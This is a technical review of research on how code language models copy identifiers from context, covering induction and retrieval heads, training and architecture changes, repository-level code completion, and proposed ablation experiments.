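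### Attention patterns in real Java files

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) studied StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, which have 720, 1,152 and 1,920 attention heads. They used Java files from outside the models' training data and cut each input to 256 tokens.

They gave the models eleven tasks. In one, they removed a single identifier, and the model had to fill it in from the code on both sides. In others, they removed a literal, an operator, a closing bracket, a line ending or a random span, and in another they fed the model random tokens. They based the identifier task on the indirect-object task and describe identifiers, unlike literals, as present in the input. But they don't report how often the missing name occurred elsewhere in the 256 tokens, and a model can't copy a name that occurs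 nowhere else.

Katzy and colleagues treated each head's attention weights for one input, a 256 by 256 grid of numbers, as a greyscale image. They trained an image model to reconstruct hidden parts of these images and used the model's internal representations to sort each head's patterns into groups. They then trained a classifier to predict whether a completion was correct, based on which group each head's pattern fell into.

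Each task had 10,000 completions, half of them correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifier was right only 55–60% of the time on identifiers, about the same as on random spans. It did best on line endings, with just over 70% accuracy for the largest model.

The low figure for identifiers is only weak evidence against copying heads. The image covers all 256 rows of the grid, but the choice of the name's first token depends directly on only one, the row for the position where the model writes that token. The grouping also combines patterns whose lines fall in different places, which Katzy and colleagues consider an advantage. A head that attends to `owner` could therefore be put in the same group as one that attends to `label`, although only one would supply the right name.

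### A diagonal that may not be induction

In one group of patterns, attention was highest on the few tokens just before the current one, with alternating stronger and weaker bands further back. Katzy and colleagues write that this resembles an induction head. A previous-token head would fit the description better, as a comparison of the expected patterns shows:

| Head | In ordinary code | In random tokens without repeats |
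|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | a continuous line just below the diagonal | the same line |
| Induction | short diagonal segments, as far from the main diagonal as the earlier match | mostly attention to the start of the text |

An induction head attends to nearby tokens only when the earlier match is nearby, so it would produce a band along the whole diagonal only if the code repeated itself every few tokens.

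The random-token task adds evidence against induction, because Katzy and colleagues found a pattern there that closely resembled this group. If one draws 256 tokens at random from StarCoder2's vocabulary of about 49,000, the expected number of matching pairs is

$$\frac{256 \times 255}{2} \times \frac{1}{49{,}000} \approx 0.67$$

An induction head would have almost nothing to match, but a head that attends to nearby tokens would behave much as it does in code. The alternating bands might come from the fastest-rotating components of rotary position embeddings. The bands may also represent only weak attention, since the researchers plotted the attention weights on a logarithmic scale, which makes weak attention easier to see.

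Katzy and colleagues did not test the heads for prefix matching or copying. They present their method as a way to find heads worth closer study, and a resemblance may be enough for that purpose.

A head can also copy without the usual induction pattern. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, penalized that pattern during training. The pattern weakened, but the models still learned to copy random tokens, by attending one position later than usual. In the running example, such a head would attend from `get` to `_name` instead of `_short`, presumably because an earlier head had already recorded `_short` there.

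### What happened when researchers disabled heads

Katzy and colleagues also set the outputs of selected heads to zero. They ranked the heads by how strongly their patterns pushed the classifier towards "right" or "wrong". For each task, they took 1,000 completions the model had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong, then subtracted the number of right answers lost from the number of errors corrected.

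Zeroing a few highly ranked heads helped. The net gain in correct completions reached 271 for line endings in the 15-billion-parameter model and 112 for string literals in the smallest model. Zeroing many heads made performance collapse. On string literals in the smallest model, zeroing 200 of the heads associated with right answers, or 100 of those associated with wrong answers, made every right answer wrong and corrected none of the wrong ones. Zeroing random heads caused a more gradual decline.

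Katzy and colleagues plot the net change for identifiers but give no numbers. The paper's headline improvement of 13.6% apparently refers to the 271 line endings out of 2,000 completions, so it doesn't measure the change for identifiers.

The improvement also depends on the test set having equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that zeroing some heads corrects 371 of the 1,000 errors and spoils 100 of the 1,000 right answers, for a net gain of 271. If the model normally gets 80% of completions right, 2,000 completions contain only 400 errors. The same intervention would correct about 148 of those errors and spoil 160 of the 1,600 right answers, for a net loss of about 12.

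Removing a few heads from either end of the ranking improved the results, so the ranking doesn't clearly separate useful heads from harmful ones. A head's patterns can help a classifier spot difficult completions even if the head doesn't affect those completions.

Katzy and colleagues suggest that a model contains several circuits for the same task. They propose that removing a few heads may settle a competition between the circuits, while performance collapses once the last circuit is gone, but say that this needs more research. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) supports the idea of spare circuits with work on random tokens. Five heads identified as induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of the benefit from copying. Removing a larger group of closely connected heads eliminated virtually all of it, though the other heads in the group did almost nothing individually.

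Researchers could therefore disable every head with a high induction score in StarCoder2 and still underestimate how much the model copies. If performance collapses after they disable hundreds of heads, that isn't informative about copying either, because removing so many probably damages everything else the model does. Splitting the Java completions by whether the missing name appears elsewhere in the context window would help. If removing a set of heads hurt only the completions where the name does appear, those heads would probably be supplying names from the context.

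### A head that looks in the right place and writes the wrong token

In *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, Miller, Rai and Yao (2025) looked more closely at individual heads in a full-size code model, studying how CodeLlama-7B closes parentheses in 168 synthetic Python prompts. (This is not the Miller who tested the docstring circuit.) For instance, after `print(str(1`, the model should produce `))`, which its tokenizer treats as one token.

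Two heads mattered most when the model needed two closing parentheses. In all three versions of the task, both attended mainly to the innermost function call that was still open. In `print(str(str(str(str(1))`, two calls are already closed, and both heads attended to the second `str`, which is the right place. They differed in what they wrote:

| Parentheses needed | Model's accuracy | Head 27.24 promotes | Head 30.0 promotes |
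|---|---|---|---|
| two | 100% | `))` | `))` |
| three | 76.2% | `))` | `)))` |
| four | 100% | `))` | `))))` |

Head 27.24 promotes two closing parentheses regardless of how many the code needs, so it helps on the first version of the task and hurts on the others.

The number of opening parentheses more simply explains the dip in accuracy on prompts that needed three closing ones. All the errors came from prompts with nine to eleven opening parentheses, while the prompts that needed four closing ones had at most eight opening ones.

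This task requires counting rather than copying, so its results aren't evidence about identifiers. But they show that attending to the right token doesn't guarantee a useful output in a real code model. Miller and colleagues relied on attention plots and the heads' direct contributions to the logits, which don't show how well the model would perform without head 27.24.

### Renamed identifiers

Researchers can change the names in the code instead of changing the model. If they replace every `zkfc_ugi` in a file with `var1`, the repetitions stay where they were, but the name loses its meaning. A model that fills in names only by copying should do about as well as before.

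*When Names Disappear* (2025) describes four kinds of renaming: numbered placeholders (`var1`), strings of look-alike characters, words from an unrelated field (`adrenaline_fd`), and misleading names (`compute_max` for a function that adds numbers). The study applied them to a different task, in which GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B and DeepSeek V3 predicted what a program does when it runs.

Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, also tested whether four models could tell if statements about a Java program's output were true. Scrambling the programs without changing what they do lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.5 percentage points. On one set of programs, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 76.5% to 64.0%.

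These figures combine renaming with three other changes, including adding useless code and rearranging control flow, so they don't measure the effect of renaming alone. One example suggests how names may help. With a method called `binomialCoefficient`, the model quoted the formula and gave the answer. On the scrambled version, it worked through the program step by step and still got the answer right.

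These drops don't measure how much models copy, because a true-or-false answer requires no copying of names. Vasson and colleagues list an earlier study in which random and misleading names both harmed code search and the detection of duplicated code, with misleading names often doing more harm. If names are replaced consistently, random and misleading ones repeat equally often, so the extra harm from misleading names presumably comes from their meaning.

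*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study on Claude Opus 4.6, comes closer to testing copying. The model had to reconstruct readable code from a scrambled version containing plausible names that didn't match what the code did. The paper reports that these names survived in the reconstructed code. The model evidently carried them over, but the result doesn't show which heads were responsible.

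A renaming test on completion would also have to control for tokenization. `var1` and `var2` may both begin with the token `var`, so an induction head at `var` would have several continuations to copy where the original names had only one. The scrambled Java example contains names like `m_00lI1`, which a tokenizer may split into many pieces. In either case, accuracy could drop because copying had become harder, even if the model did not need the names' meaning. The new names should therefore have as many tokens as the old ones and share prefixes only where the old ones did.

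### Training without credit for induction

Şahin and colleagues changed what models learn in the first place, using a method called HAPAX after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model still reads the whole text, but training ignores its predictions wherever induction could have supplied the answer. The token at position $j$ doesn't count if the same pair of tokens has occurred before:

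$$(x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \quad \text{for some } i < j$$

If the last line of the running example were completed as `label = zkfc_ugi.get_short_name()`, only `label` and the equals sign after it would count, because every later token follows the same token as in line 4. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 41.7 billion tokens of general text, and this rule excluded 31.7% of them. The share would presumably be higher in a dataset containing only code.

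By the end of training, the HAPAX model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary model at repeating random tokens. Training on fewer tokens doesn't explain the drop. After 5,000 training steps, an ordinary model scored 93.7%, a model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5%, and the HAPAX model scored 13.3%. The HAPAX model also developed only one head with an induction score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

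The researchers then compared the final models on tasks with five examples in the prompt:

| Task | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the first of three words | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| Find the person named in a text | 72.0% | 19.9% |
| Give a country's capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Put a verb in the past tense | 55.3% | 78.2% |
| Average of 34 tasks that call for a new answer | 20.6% | 19.5% |

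The HAPAX model did much worse than the ordinary model at picking an answer out of the prompt but about as well on average at producing a new one. The ordinary model's small lead on the 34 tasks came partly from copying, because some answers also appeared among the examples. When the researchers prevented this, the HAPAX model led 22.1% to 15.1%.

Olsson and colleagues linked induction heads to a sudden improvement in in-context learning early in training. This jump seems to have come largely from copying, since the ordinary model no longer showed it when Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that induction could not predict.

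Copying matters a lot for predicting ordinary text. After 5,000 steps, the average loss on new text was 2.67 nats for the ordinary model and 3.76 for the HAPAX model, so the ordinary model assigned about three times as much probability to the correct token, on a geometric average.

This gap probably overstates the importance of induction heads, because HAPAX removes the incentive to copy and also encourages the model to avoid copying. A token counts toward the training loss only if it did not follow the current token earlier in the text, so the model can lower its loss by making all the earlier continuations less likely. After `zkfc_ugi.` in the running example, it would learn to avoid both `get` and `info`. This fits the finding that six of the ten heads with the highest induction scores in the HAPAX model lowered the logit of the token to copy, compared with two in the ordinary model.

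Heads that carry whole words developed about as well in the HAPAX model as in the ordinary one, according to Feucht and colleagues' concept-level score. HAPAX therefore seems to weaken mainly the token-by-token route, so a HAPAX model would probably be bad at reusing invented names like `zkfc_ugi`. This is a guess, because none of the researchers' tasks involved code.

A stricter version of HAPAX also ignored near-matches, such as "National" with and without a leading space. It excluded 52.5% of the tokens and cut random-copying accuracy by 89%, which suggests that models also learn to copy from approximate matches. But the stricter rule removed a lot of other training signal too, and the average on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%.

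While training a model with 160 million parameters, Şahin and colleagues reset the weights of every head whose induction score passed 0.3, but the model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as an ordinary one. Models apparently keep developing ways to copy as long as the training text makes copying useful.

### Giving copying its own component

*Copy-Paste Language Models* leaves the training text alone and gives the model a copy head at the output. This head compares the model's final state at the current position with its final state at each earlier one, and turns the match scores into weights $\alpha_j$. The probability of copying token $v$ is the sum of the weights at all positions where $v$ occurs:

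$$p_{\text{copy}}(v) = \sum_{j \le t,\; x_j = v} \alpha_j \qquad\qquad p(v) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{vocab}}(v) + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

A learned gate $\lambda$ decides how much to rely on copying.

The 1.7-billion-parameter models with a copy head have 4 induction heads elsewhere in the network instead of the usual 13 to 15. The versions that could attend to the whole text in at least some layers copied random sequences almost perfectly at every length tested. An ordinary model with full attention got worse as the distance grew. Its loss when repeating 1,024 random tokens was 13.8 nats, higher than the 10.8 nats it would get by giving every token in the vocabulary equal probability.

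The researchers conclude that the copy head takes over work that ordinary models spread across many heads. A model can evidently copy well without a dozen induction heads, but it still needs a mechanism, such as the copy head, that finds an earlier position and promotes the token there. The copy head probably still depends on previous-token heads in the layers below.

The count may also miss heads that still help with copying, such as heads that read from the next position, as in the penalty experiment. Ablating the remaining heads on text with repeated names would better measure what they do.

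The models trained on educational web pages, but the researchers did include some tests on code. HumanEval and MBPP ask for short programs, and the researchers ran them after further training on instructions. The last column is the code category of LongBench, a set of tests with long inputs. Each cell gives the ordinary model's score first and then the score with the copy head:

| What the layers can attend to | HumanEval | MBPP | LongBench code |
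|---|---|---|---|
| the whole text | 20.4 → 21.1 | 16.9 → 17.5 | 15.4 → 18.6 |
| the whole text in some layers, 256 tokens in others | 19.8 → 22.1 | 19.0 → 17.4 | 17.4 → 25.6 |
| only the last 256 tokens | 15.4 → 19.2 | 16.1 → 20.8 | 14.8 → 25.0 |

The largest gains are on long inputs in models that limit how far back some or all layers can attend, where one would expect a copy head to help most. But these scores don't separate reused names from the rest of the code. The copy head also improved predictions of tokens that the models didn't copy. When the researchers stopped its training signal from reaching the rest of the network, most of the benefit disappeared. The higher scores may therefore come from better training in general.

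The gate makes copying visible again, as it was in the pointer networks. In tests on long PDF documents, the models relied more on the copy head as the context grew. The same measurement on Java or Python files, with identifiers counted separately, would show how often such a model uses its copy head to reuse a name.

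## Distant definitions in repository-level completion, 2023–2026

In a project with many files, the next name often comes from a class or function in another file. Suppose that the running example has not yet called any method of `zkfc_ugi`, and that the editor has put other files from the project ahead of the current one:

```python
# accounts.py
class LoginUser:
    def __init__(self, config):
        ...

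    def get_short_name(self):
        ...

# Thousands of tokens from other files

# controller.py
from accounts import LoginUser

zkfc_ugi = LoginUser(config)
label = zkfc_ugi.
```

The next token is still `get`, but now it appears only in the class definition. For the model to copy it, a search tool that runs separately from the model must first pick `accounts.py` from the project's files. Attention heads must then carry the method name from the definition to the final dot. Researchers also call the search step "retrieval", but it doesn't involve retrieval heads.

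Most studies of this task use real code, but they measure only whether the completion is correct. They don't show whether an error came from the search tool or the model.

### What the search tool finds

A typical search tool cuts the other files into chunks and compares each chunk with the last few lines before the cursor. A common measure is *Jaccard similarity*, the number of tokens that two pieces of code share divided by the number of different tokens in both together:

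$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Treat each name or keyword in the example as one token and ignore punctuation. The last two lines of `controller.py` contain `zkfc_ugi`, `LoginUser`, `config` and `label`. They share two of these with the class definition, out of nine different tokens, so the similarity is 0.22. Now suppose that a third file contains this:

```python
backup_ugi = LoginUser(config)
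label = backup_ugi.get_short_name()
```

This chunk shares three tokens out of six, for a score of 0.5, so the tool ranks it above the definition. It may also be easier to copy from, because `get` follows a dot in this chunk, as it should at the cursor, but follows `def` in the definition. An induction head that matches only the dot could copy `get` from the chunk but not from the definition.

*RepoBench* (Liu, Xu and McAuley, 2023) measured how well search tools find definitions in recent Python and Java projects. The candidates were the pieces of code that a file's import statements point to, and only one of them defined what the next line used. On the harder Python tests, which averaged about 18 candidates, Jaccard similarity ranked the right one first in 10.0% of cases, compared with 6.4% for a random choice. The best tool, a neural network called UniXcoder, ranked it first in 17.7% of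 cases and in the top five in 53.5%.

Liu and colleagues then gave the chosen code to Codex, an OpenAI model, and asked for the next line. They separated the first line in a file that uses an imported name from later lines that use one. The table gives the share of Python lines that Codex predicted exactly:

| Code from other files in the prompt | First use | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| none | 26.8% | 37.6% |
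| random snippets | 28.1% | 38.8% |
| only the relevant definition | 30.6% | 40.7% |
| UniXcoder's choices, most similar first | 31.0% | 40.7% |
| UniXcoder's choices, most similar last | 32.1% | 40.6% |

Even with no other files, Codex did about 11 points better on later uses than on first uses. Copying from the earlier use would explain this, though later uses may also be on simpler lines. Code from other files added up to 5.4 points for first uses and about 3 for later ones, which is also consistent with copying. But the code UniXcoder selected also added over 2 points on lines that used no imported name, so some of the benefit does not come from finding a definition.

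Liu and colleagues conclude that the most similar code should go last, next to the line being completed, but the evidence is weak. Moving it there improved results by 1.1 points for first uses in Python, but made almost no difference for later uses and changed the Java results by at most 0.3 points. The prompts were also no longer than 6,400 tokens, so even the first snippet was not very far away.

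### Added context that changes nothing

Adding code from other files to the prompt often has no effect. *REPOFORMER* (Wu, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) compared completions with and without retrieved code in four models with 1 to 16 billion parameters. The retrieved code helped in at most about 20% of cases and made no difference in more than 60%. In API completion, it also made the results worse in about 20% of cases.

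Retrieved code did harm less often when the models wrote whole Python functions that were checked with unit tests. Out of 455 functions, it turned 53 of StarCoder's failures into passes and 16 passes into failures, and left the other 386 results unchanged. Wu and colleagues found that in most of the unchanged cases, the model had written identical code with and without retrieval.

Repoformer is a model trained to predict from the current file whether a search would be worthwhile. Skipping searches mostly saved time. On API calls, the smallest version scored 72.7 out of 100 for similarity to the programmer's code when it searched in 61% of cases, and 72.0 when it always searched. A model of the same size without the extra training scored 69.2 when it always searched, so most of the improvement came from the training rather than from skipping searches.

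A finer measurement takes the chunks one at a time. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact-driven Context Filtering For Cross-file Code Completion*, calculated how much each chunk $c$ changed the log-probability $L$ of the programmer's code $Y$, given the current file $F$. With the sign arranged so that a positive score means the chunk helped, the score is

$$S(c) = \frac{L(Y \mid F, c) - L(Y \mid F)}{|L(Y \mid F)|}$$

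The researchers counted a chunk as helpful if it scored above 10% and harmful if it scored below −5%. Of the ten chunks that Jaccard similarity ranked highest for each API call, 15% were helpful and 5.6% were harmful. About half of the calls had no helpful chunk. When the researchers removed the harmful chunks, a 3-billion-parameter StarCoder model got 50.0% of the calls exactly right, up from 47.3%. A real editor couldn't filter chunks this way, because computing the score requires the correct completion.

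The formula is a kind of ablation of the prompt rather than of the model's heads. It would be more informative about copying if researchers calculated it only for the tokens of a reused name, since $Y$ also includes brackets, keywords and everything else in the completion.

A chunk may leave the completion unchanged because it is irrelevant, because the model could already predict the answer, or because the model's heads failed to use the chunk. The chunk may also have raised the right name's score, but not by enough to change the completion. *CARET* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives some indication that near misses are common. With ten completions sampled per task from a small DeepSeek-Coder model, counting a task as solved if any of the ten was right raised the success rate by up to 18.4 percentage points over a single greedy completion.

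This doesn't show that the model used a definition. In a similar test with no code from other files, drawing ten completions raised the success rate on whole lines from 27.6% to 40.3%. To detect a definition's effect on a near miss, one would have to measure the logit difference between the right name and a wrong one, both with and without the definition in the prompt.

### Functions that the model overlooks

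Models sometimes fail to use relevant code that is already in the prompt. *Aligning LLMs to Fully Utilize the Cross-file Context in Repository-level Code Completion* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with about 16,000 tokens of context, including a function called `_hash_naive`. The programmer's next line was `hashed_value += _hash_naive(data[i])`. Instead of calling the function, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote its own formula, `data[i] * 31 ** i`, and aiXcoder-7B wrote `data[i] * i`.

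The researchers suspect that ordinary training teaches models to neglect distant code, because nearby code usually predicts the next token best. To counteract this, they built 120,000 training examples in which the missing code either calls a function from another file or resembles code elsewhere in the project. They created aiXcoder-7B-v2 by training aiXcoder-7B first to produce the missing code, then to prefer it to the model's own wrong completions.

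On test lines that call a function from another file, the share of calls with the right function name rose from 83.4% to 94.4% in Python and from 76.4% to 81.3% in Go. The original model already chose the right name most of the time, but it may not have taken that name from another file, because the test allows the same name to appear elsewhere in the current file, including after the cursor.

Li and colleagues checked that more training of the ordinary kind did not produce the same improvement. But another of their tests casts doubt on the idea that the model learned to make better use of distant code. They removed all the code from other files and tested both models again:

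| Model | Current file only | With other files | Gain from other files |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiXcoder-7B | 46.1% | 60.4% | 14.3 points |
| aiXcoder-7B-v2 | 53.1% | 68.0% | 14.9 points |

The new model scored 7.0 points higher without the other files and 7.6 points higher with them, so almost all of the improvement remained when there was no distant code to read. The models may well underuse distant definitions, but these results don't show that the training fixed this.

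### Chains of functions in synthetic code

Assogba and Ren (2024), in *Evaluating Long Range Dependency Handling in Code Generation LLMs*, avoided both the search tool and any help from familiar names. They always put the needed functions in the prompt and made up every name from random letters and digits. Here is a constructed example of their two-step task:

```python
def qmz_4821_tobv():
    return "wjxkepzqua"

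# Thousands of tokens of unrelated functions

def hrc_0937_lyst():
    return qmz_4821_tobv()

assert hrc_0937_lyst() == "
```

The model has to complete the string. In the one-step task, the function in the last line returns the string itself. The three-step task adds another call to the chain, and in the hardest task the function joins the strings that two others return. The filler came from a set of standalone Python functions. Some prompts contained up to five *distractors*, functions with random names and strings of their own. The prompts were 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens long.

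Eight models, including StarCoder, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-4o, did worse as the chains grew longer, and worst when they had to join two strings. With distractors in the prompt, about 10% of all answers were a distractor's string. Wrong answers were usually wrong from beginning to end: correcting one took 10.97 single-character edits on average, and the expected answer was 11 characters long, counting the closing quote. The models therefore failed to find the right string more often than they miscopied it.

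Two of the models, Mistral-7B and StarCoder2-7B, have sliding windows that let each layer attend only to the last 4,096 tokens. In 8,000-token prompts, neither could do even the one-step task when the function was more than about 4,000 tokens back. In theory, information can travel further by moving one window per layer, or about 131,000 tokens across Mistral's 32 layers. But a position halfway along would have to store the string before the last line shows which function's string is needed.

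Assogba and Ren then changed Mistral's attention window. With 2,048 tokens, the model failed at shorter distances. With 8,192 tokens, its accuracy declined for distant functions but didn't fall to zero. This is fairly direct evidence from code that a model must attend to a distant definition to copy from it. It doesn't show which heads do this, because a smaller window restricts every head.

In most conditions, models also did worse when a function called another that came later in the prompt, which Assogba and Ren call a *forward reference*. The largest drop was 44.9%, for StarCoderBase-7B on the three-step task. GPT-4o lost up to 12.3%.

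The variable-binding experiments suggest a reason. At each line, the small model trained on assignments fetched the value from an earlier line, so the last lookup was short. A code model could do the same in the example above, where the stream at the call to `qmz_4821_tobv` can collect information about the string. If the two functions were in the opposite order, that information would not exist yet when the model read the call, and the model would have to do more of the lookup at the end. This is a conjecture, because Assogba and Ren measured only the models' answers.

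Adding comments that state the dependencies between functions improved accuracy on the multi-step tasks up to threefold. Code editors could add such comments automatically, or put imported files before the files that import them. It is uncertain how much this would help in real projects, since real names contain clues that random ones don't. The tests are also dated, as current models accept far more than 8,000 tokens.

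### The missing experiment

No one appears to have identified retrieval heads on repository code or measured how removing them affects a code model. In the nearest studies, Miller and colleagues examined individual heads in a code model, but only for closing parentheses, and Lin and colleagues masked retrieval heads in tests using planted strings and HotpotQA, a set of English questions that require several facts.

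A suitable experiment would start with completions from real projects where the correct name appears only once in the prompt, in its definition. The researchers would then make three changes.

First, they would move the definition to, for example, 500 or 50,000 tokens before the cursor, keeping the total length and the other files the same.

Second, they would rename the method consistently, from `get_short_name` to `fetch_short_name`. With $d = z_{\text{get}} - z_{\text{fetch}}$ for the logit difference at the final dot, the model's reliance on the definition is

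$$R = d_{\text{original}} - d_{\text{renamed}}$$

$R$ is zero if the model ignores the definition, and large if the model copies the name from it, even when its training makes it favour `get` in both versions.

Third, they would ablate the suspected retrieval heads. They should choose these heads on one set of projects and test them on another. They should also use a measure such as LOCOS alongside the retrieval score, in case a head attends to `LoginUser` and writes `get`. For comparison, they would ablate many random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads from every layer and outputs of similar size. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

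| Heads removed | $R$ at 500 tokens | $R$ at 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| suspected retrieval heads | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| matched random heads | 4.8 | 3.8 |

These numbers would mean that the model relies on the suspected heads for distant definitions but hardly at all for near ones. If $R$ fell equally at both distances, the heads would be copying names regardless of distance. The researchers should also check completions that need no definition. If disabling the heads harms those too, the heads are probably doing something more general.

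### Outdated definitions

Copying well is a disadvantage when the code in the prompt is wrong. Search tools often work from a stored index of the project, which may contain outdated versions of functions.

Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, tested models on 17 functions whose arguments had been changed by programmers in five popular Python projects, including Flask and Requests. The models had to complete a short piece of code that calls the function, given its current definition, its old one, both or neither. The prompts didn't label which version was current. The researchers checked the form of each call but didn't run the code.

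| Definition in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: outdated calls | Correct calls | gpt-4.1-mini: outdated calls | Correct calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| current | 0 | 17 | 0 | 15 |
| old | 15 | 0 | 13 | 1 |
| neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without any definition, the models usually wrote a call that matched neither version. The old definition therefore led them to write outdated calls. In 22 of these 28 calls, the model left out an argument that the current version requires.

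Weng and colleagues' results can't distinguish blind copying of whatever the search returned from a more careful use of the evidence. The researchers argue that the models weren't simply copying, because they made no outdated calls when the prompt contained the current definition. But a model that copied blindly would produce the same results, copying the current arguments when given the current definition and the old ones when given the old definition.

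When the prompt contained both definitions, Qwen made 4 outdated calls out of 17 and gpt-4.1-mini made 5, whichever definition came first. Picking a version at random would have made about half of the calls outdated. The surrounding code may have contained a variable that only the current version needs. The models may also have preferred the longer list of arguments, which usually belonged to the current version. One could separate these explanations by testing whether the models prefer the old version of functions that have lost an argument.

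With only 17 functions, the exact rates are uncertain. Weng and colleagues also used Qwen to filter the examples, but without that filter Qwen still made outdated calls for 15 of 19 functions. They instructed the models to use the retrieved code, so they treat the result as an upper bound rather than an estimate of how often this happens in practice.

The effect on behaviour is clear, but the role of copying heads is a guess. To call a function correctly from its definition, the model also has to supply a suitable value for each argument, which takes more than copying. If retrieval heads are responsible, ablating them should turn outdated calls into calls that match neither version, as happened when the prompt contained no definition.

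### Reproduced bugs

Models also reproduce bugs that programmers have made. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models on code where programmers had introduced a bug. On average, the models wrote about 151 correct completions and 149 buggy ones. GPT-4 was right in 12.27% of these cases, compared with 29.85% for ordinary code. Of the bugs the models wrote, 44.44% were identical to the programmers' original bugs.

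Copying heads are not necessarily the cause of this, because a model can write an old bug that isn't in the prompt. It may have memorised the buggy line in training, or it may make the same mistake as the programmer because the wrong line looks more natural. Some agreement is likely because the test includes only places where people made mistakes.

To test for copying, researchers could put a similar function earlier in the prompt, once with the bug and once with the fix. A model that copies should reproduce the bug much more often when the earlier function contains it. If ablating the model's induction and retrieval heads removed that difference, and ablating matched random heads did not, the induction and retrieval heads would be responsible for the copied bugs. Any bugs that still appeared with the fixed version in the prompt would need another explanation.

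### Loops of repeated code

Sometimes a model keeps repeating its own output. *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation* (2025) gives an example in which CodeLlama writes one `elif` branch after another, each with a different condition. According to the paper, the opening `elif` acts as an anchor, and each repetition makes the next one more likely, until the model is very unlikely to write anything else. *Code Copycat Conundrum* (2025) studies repetition more broadly, in code models with 1 to 34 billion parameters.

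Induction heads could produce this kind of feedback. In the earlier arithmetic, one match with a score of 4 got about 5% of a head's attention when 999 other positions had a score of 0. Suppose that each earlier `elif` branch adds another such match. With $n$ earlier branches, the share of the head's attention on `elif` is

$$\frac{n\,e^4}{n\,e^4 + 999}$$

This is about 21% after five branches and 52% after twenty. If the head's OV circuit copies what it reads, its contribution to the logit for `elif` grows in proportion. Copy suppression might normally limit this growth, but a strong enough loop could overcome it.

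The arithmetic shows that an induction head could strengthen a loop, but it doesn't show that one caused the loop in CodeLlama. The conditions in that example also change from branch to branch, so literal copying would explain only why the model keeps returning to `elif`. The model would have to produce each new condition in some other way, perhaps with heads that match similar contexts instead of identical tokens.

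An ablation could test this directly. Researchers could let the model write several branches, remove its induction heads, and measure whether the probability of another `elif` falls more than when they remove matched random heads. They would also need to run the test on programs that need another branch, because an intervention that prevents every `elif` would stop the loops but also break correct code.
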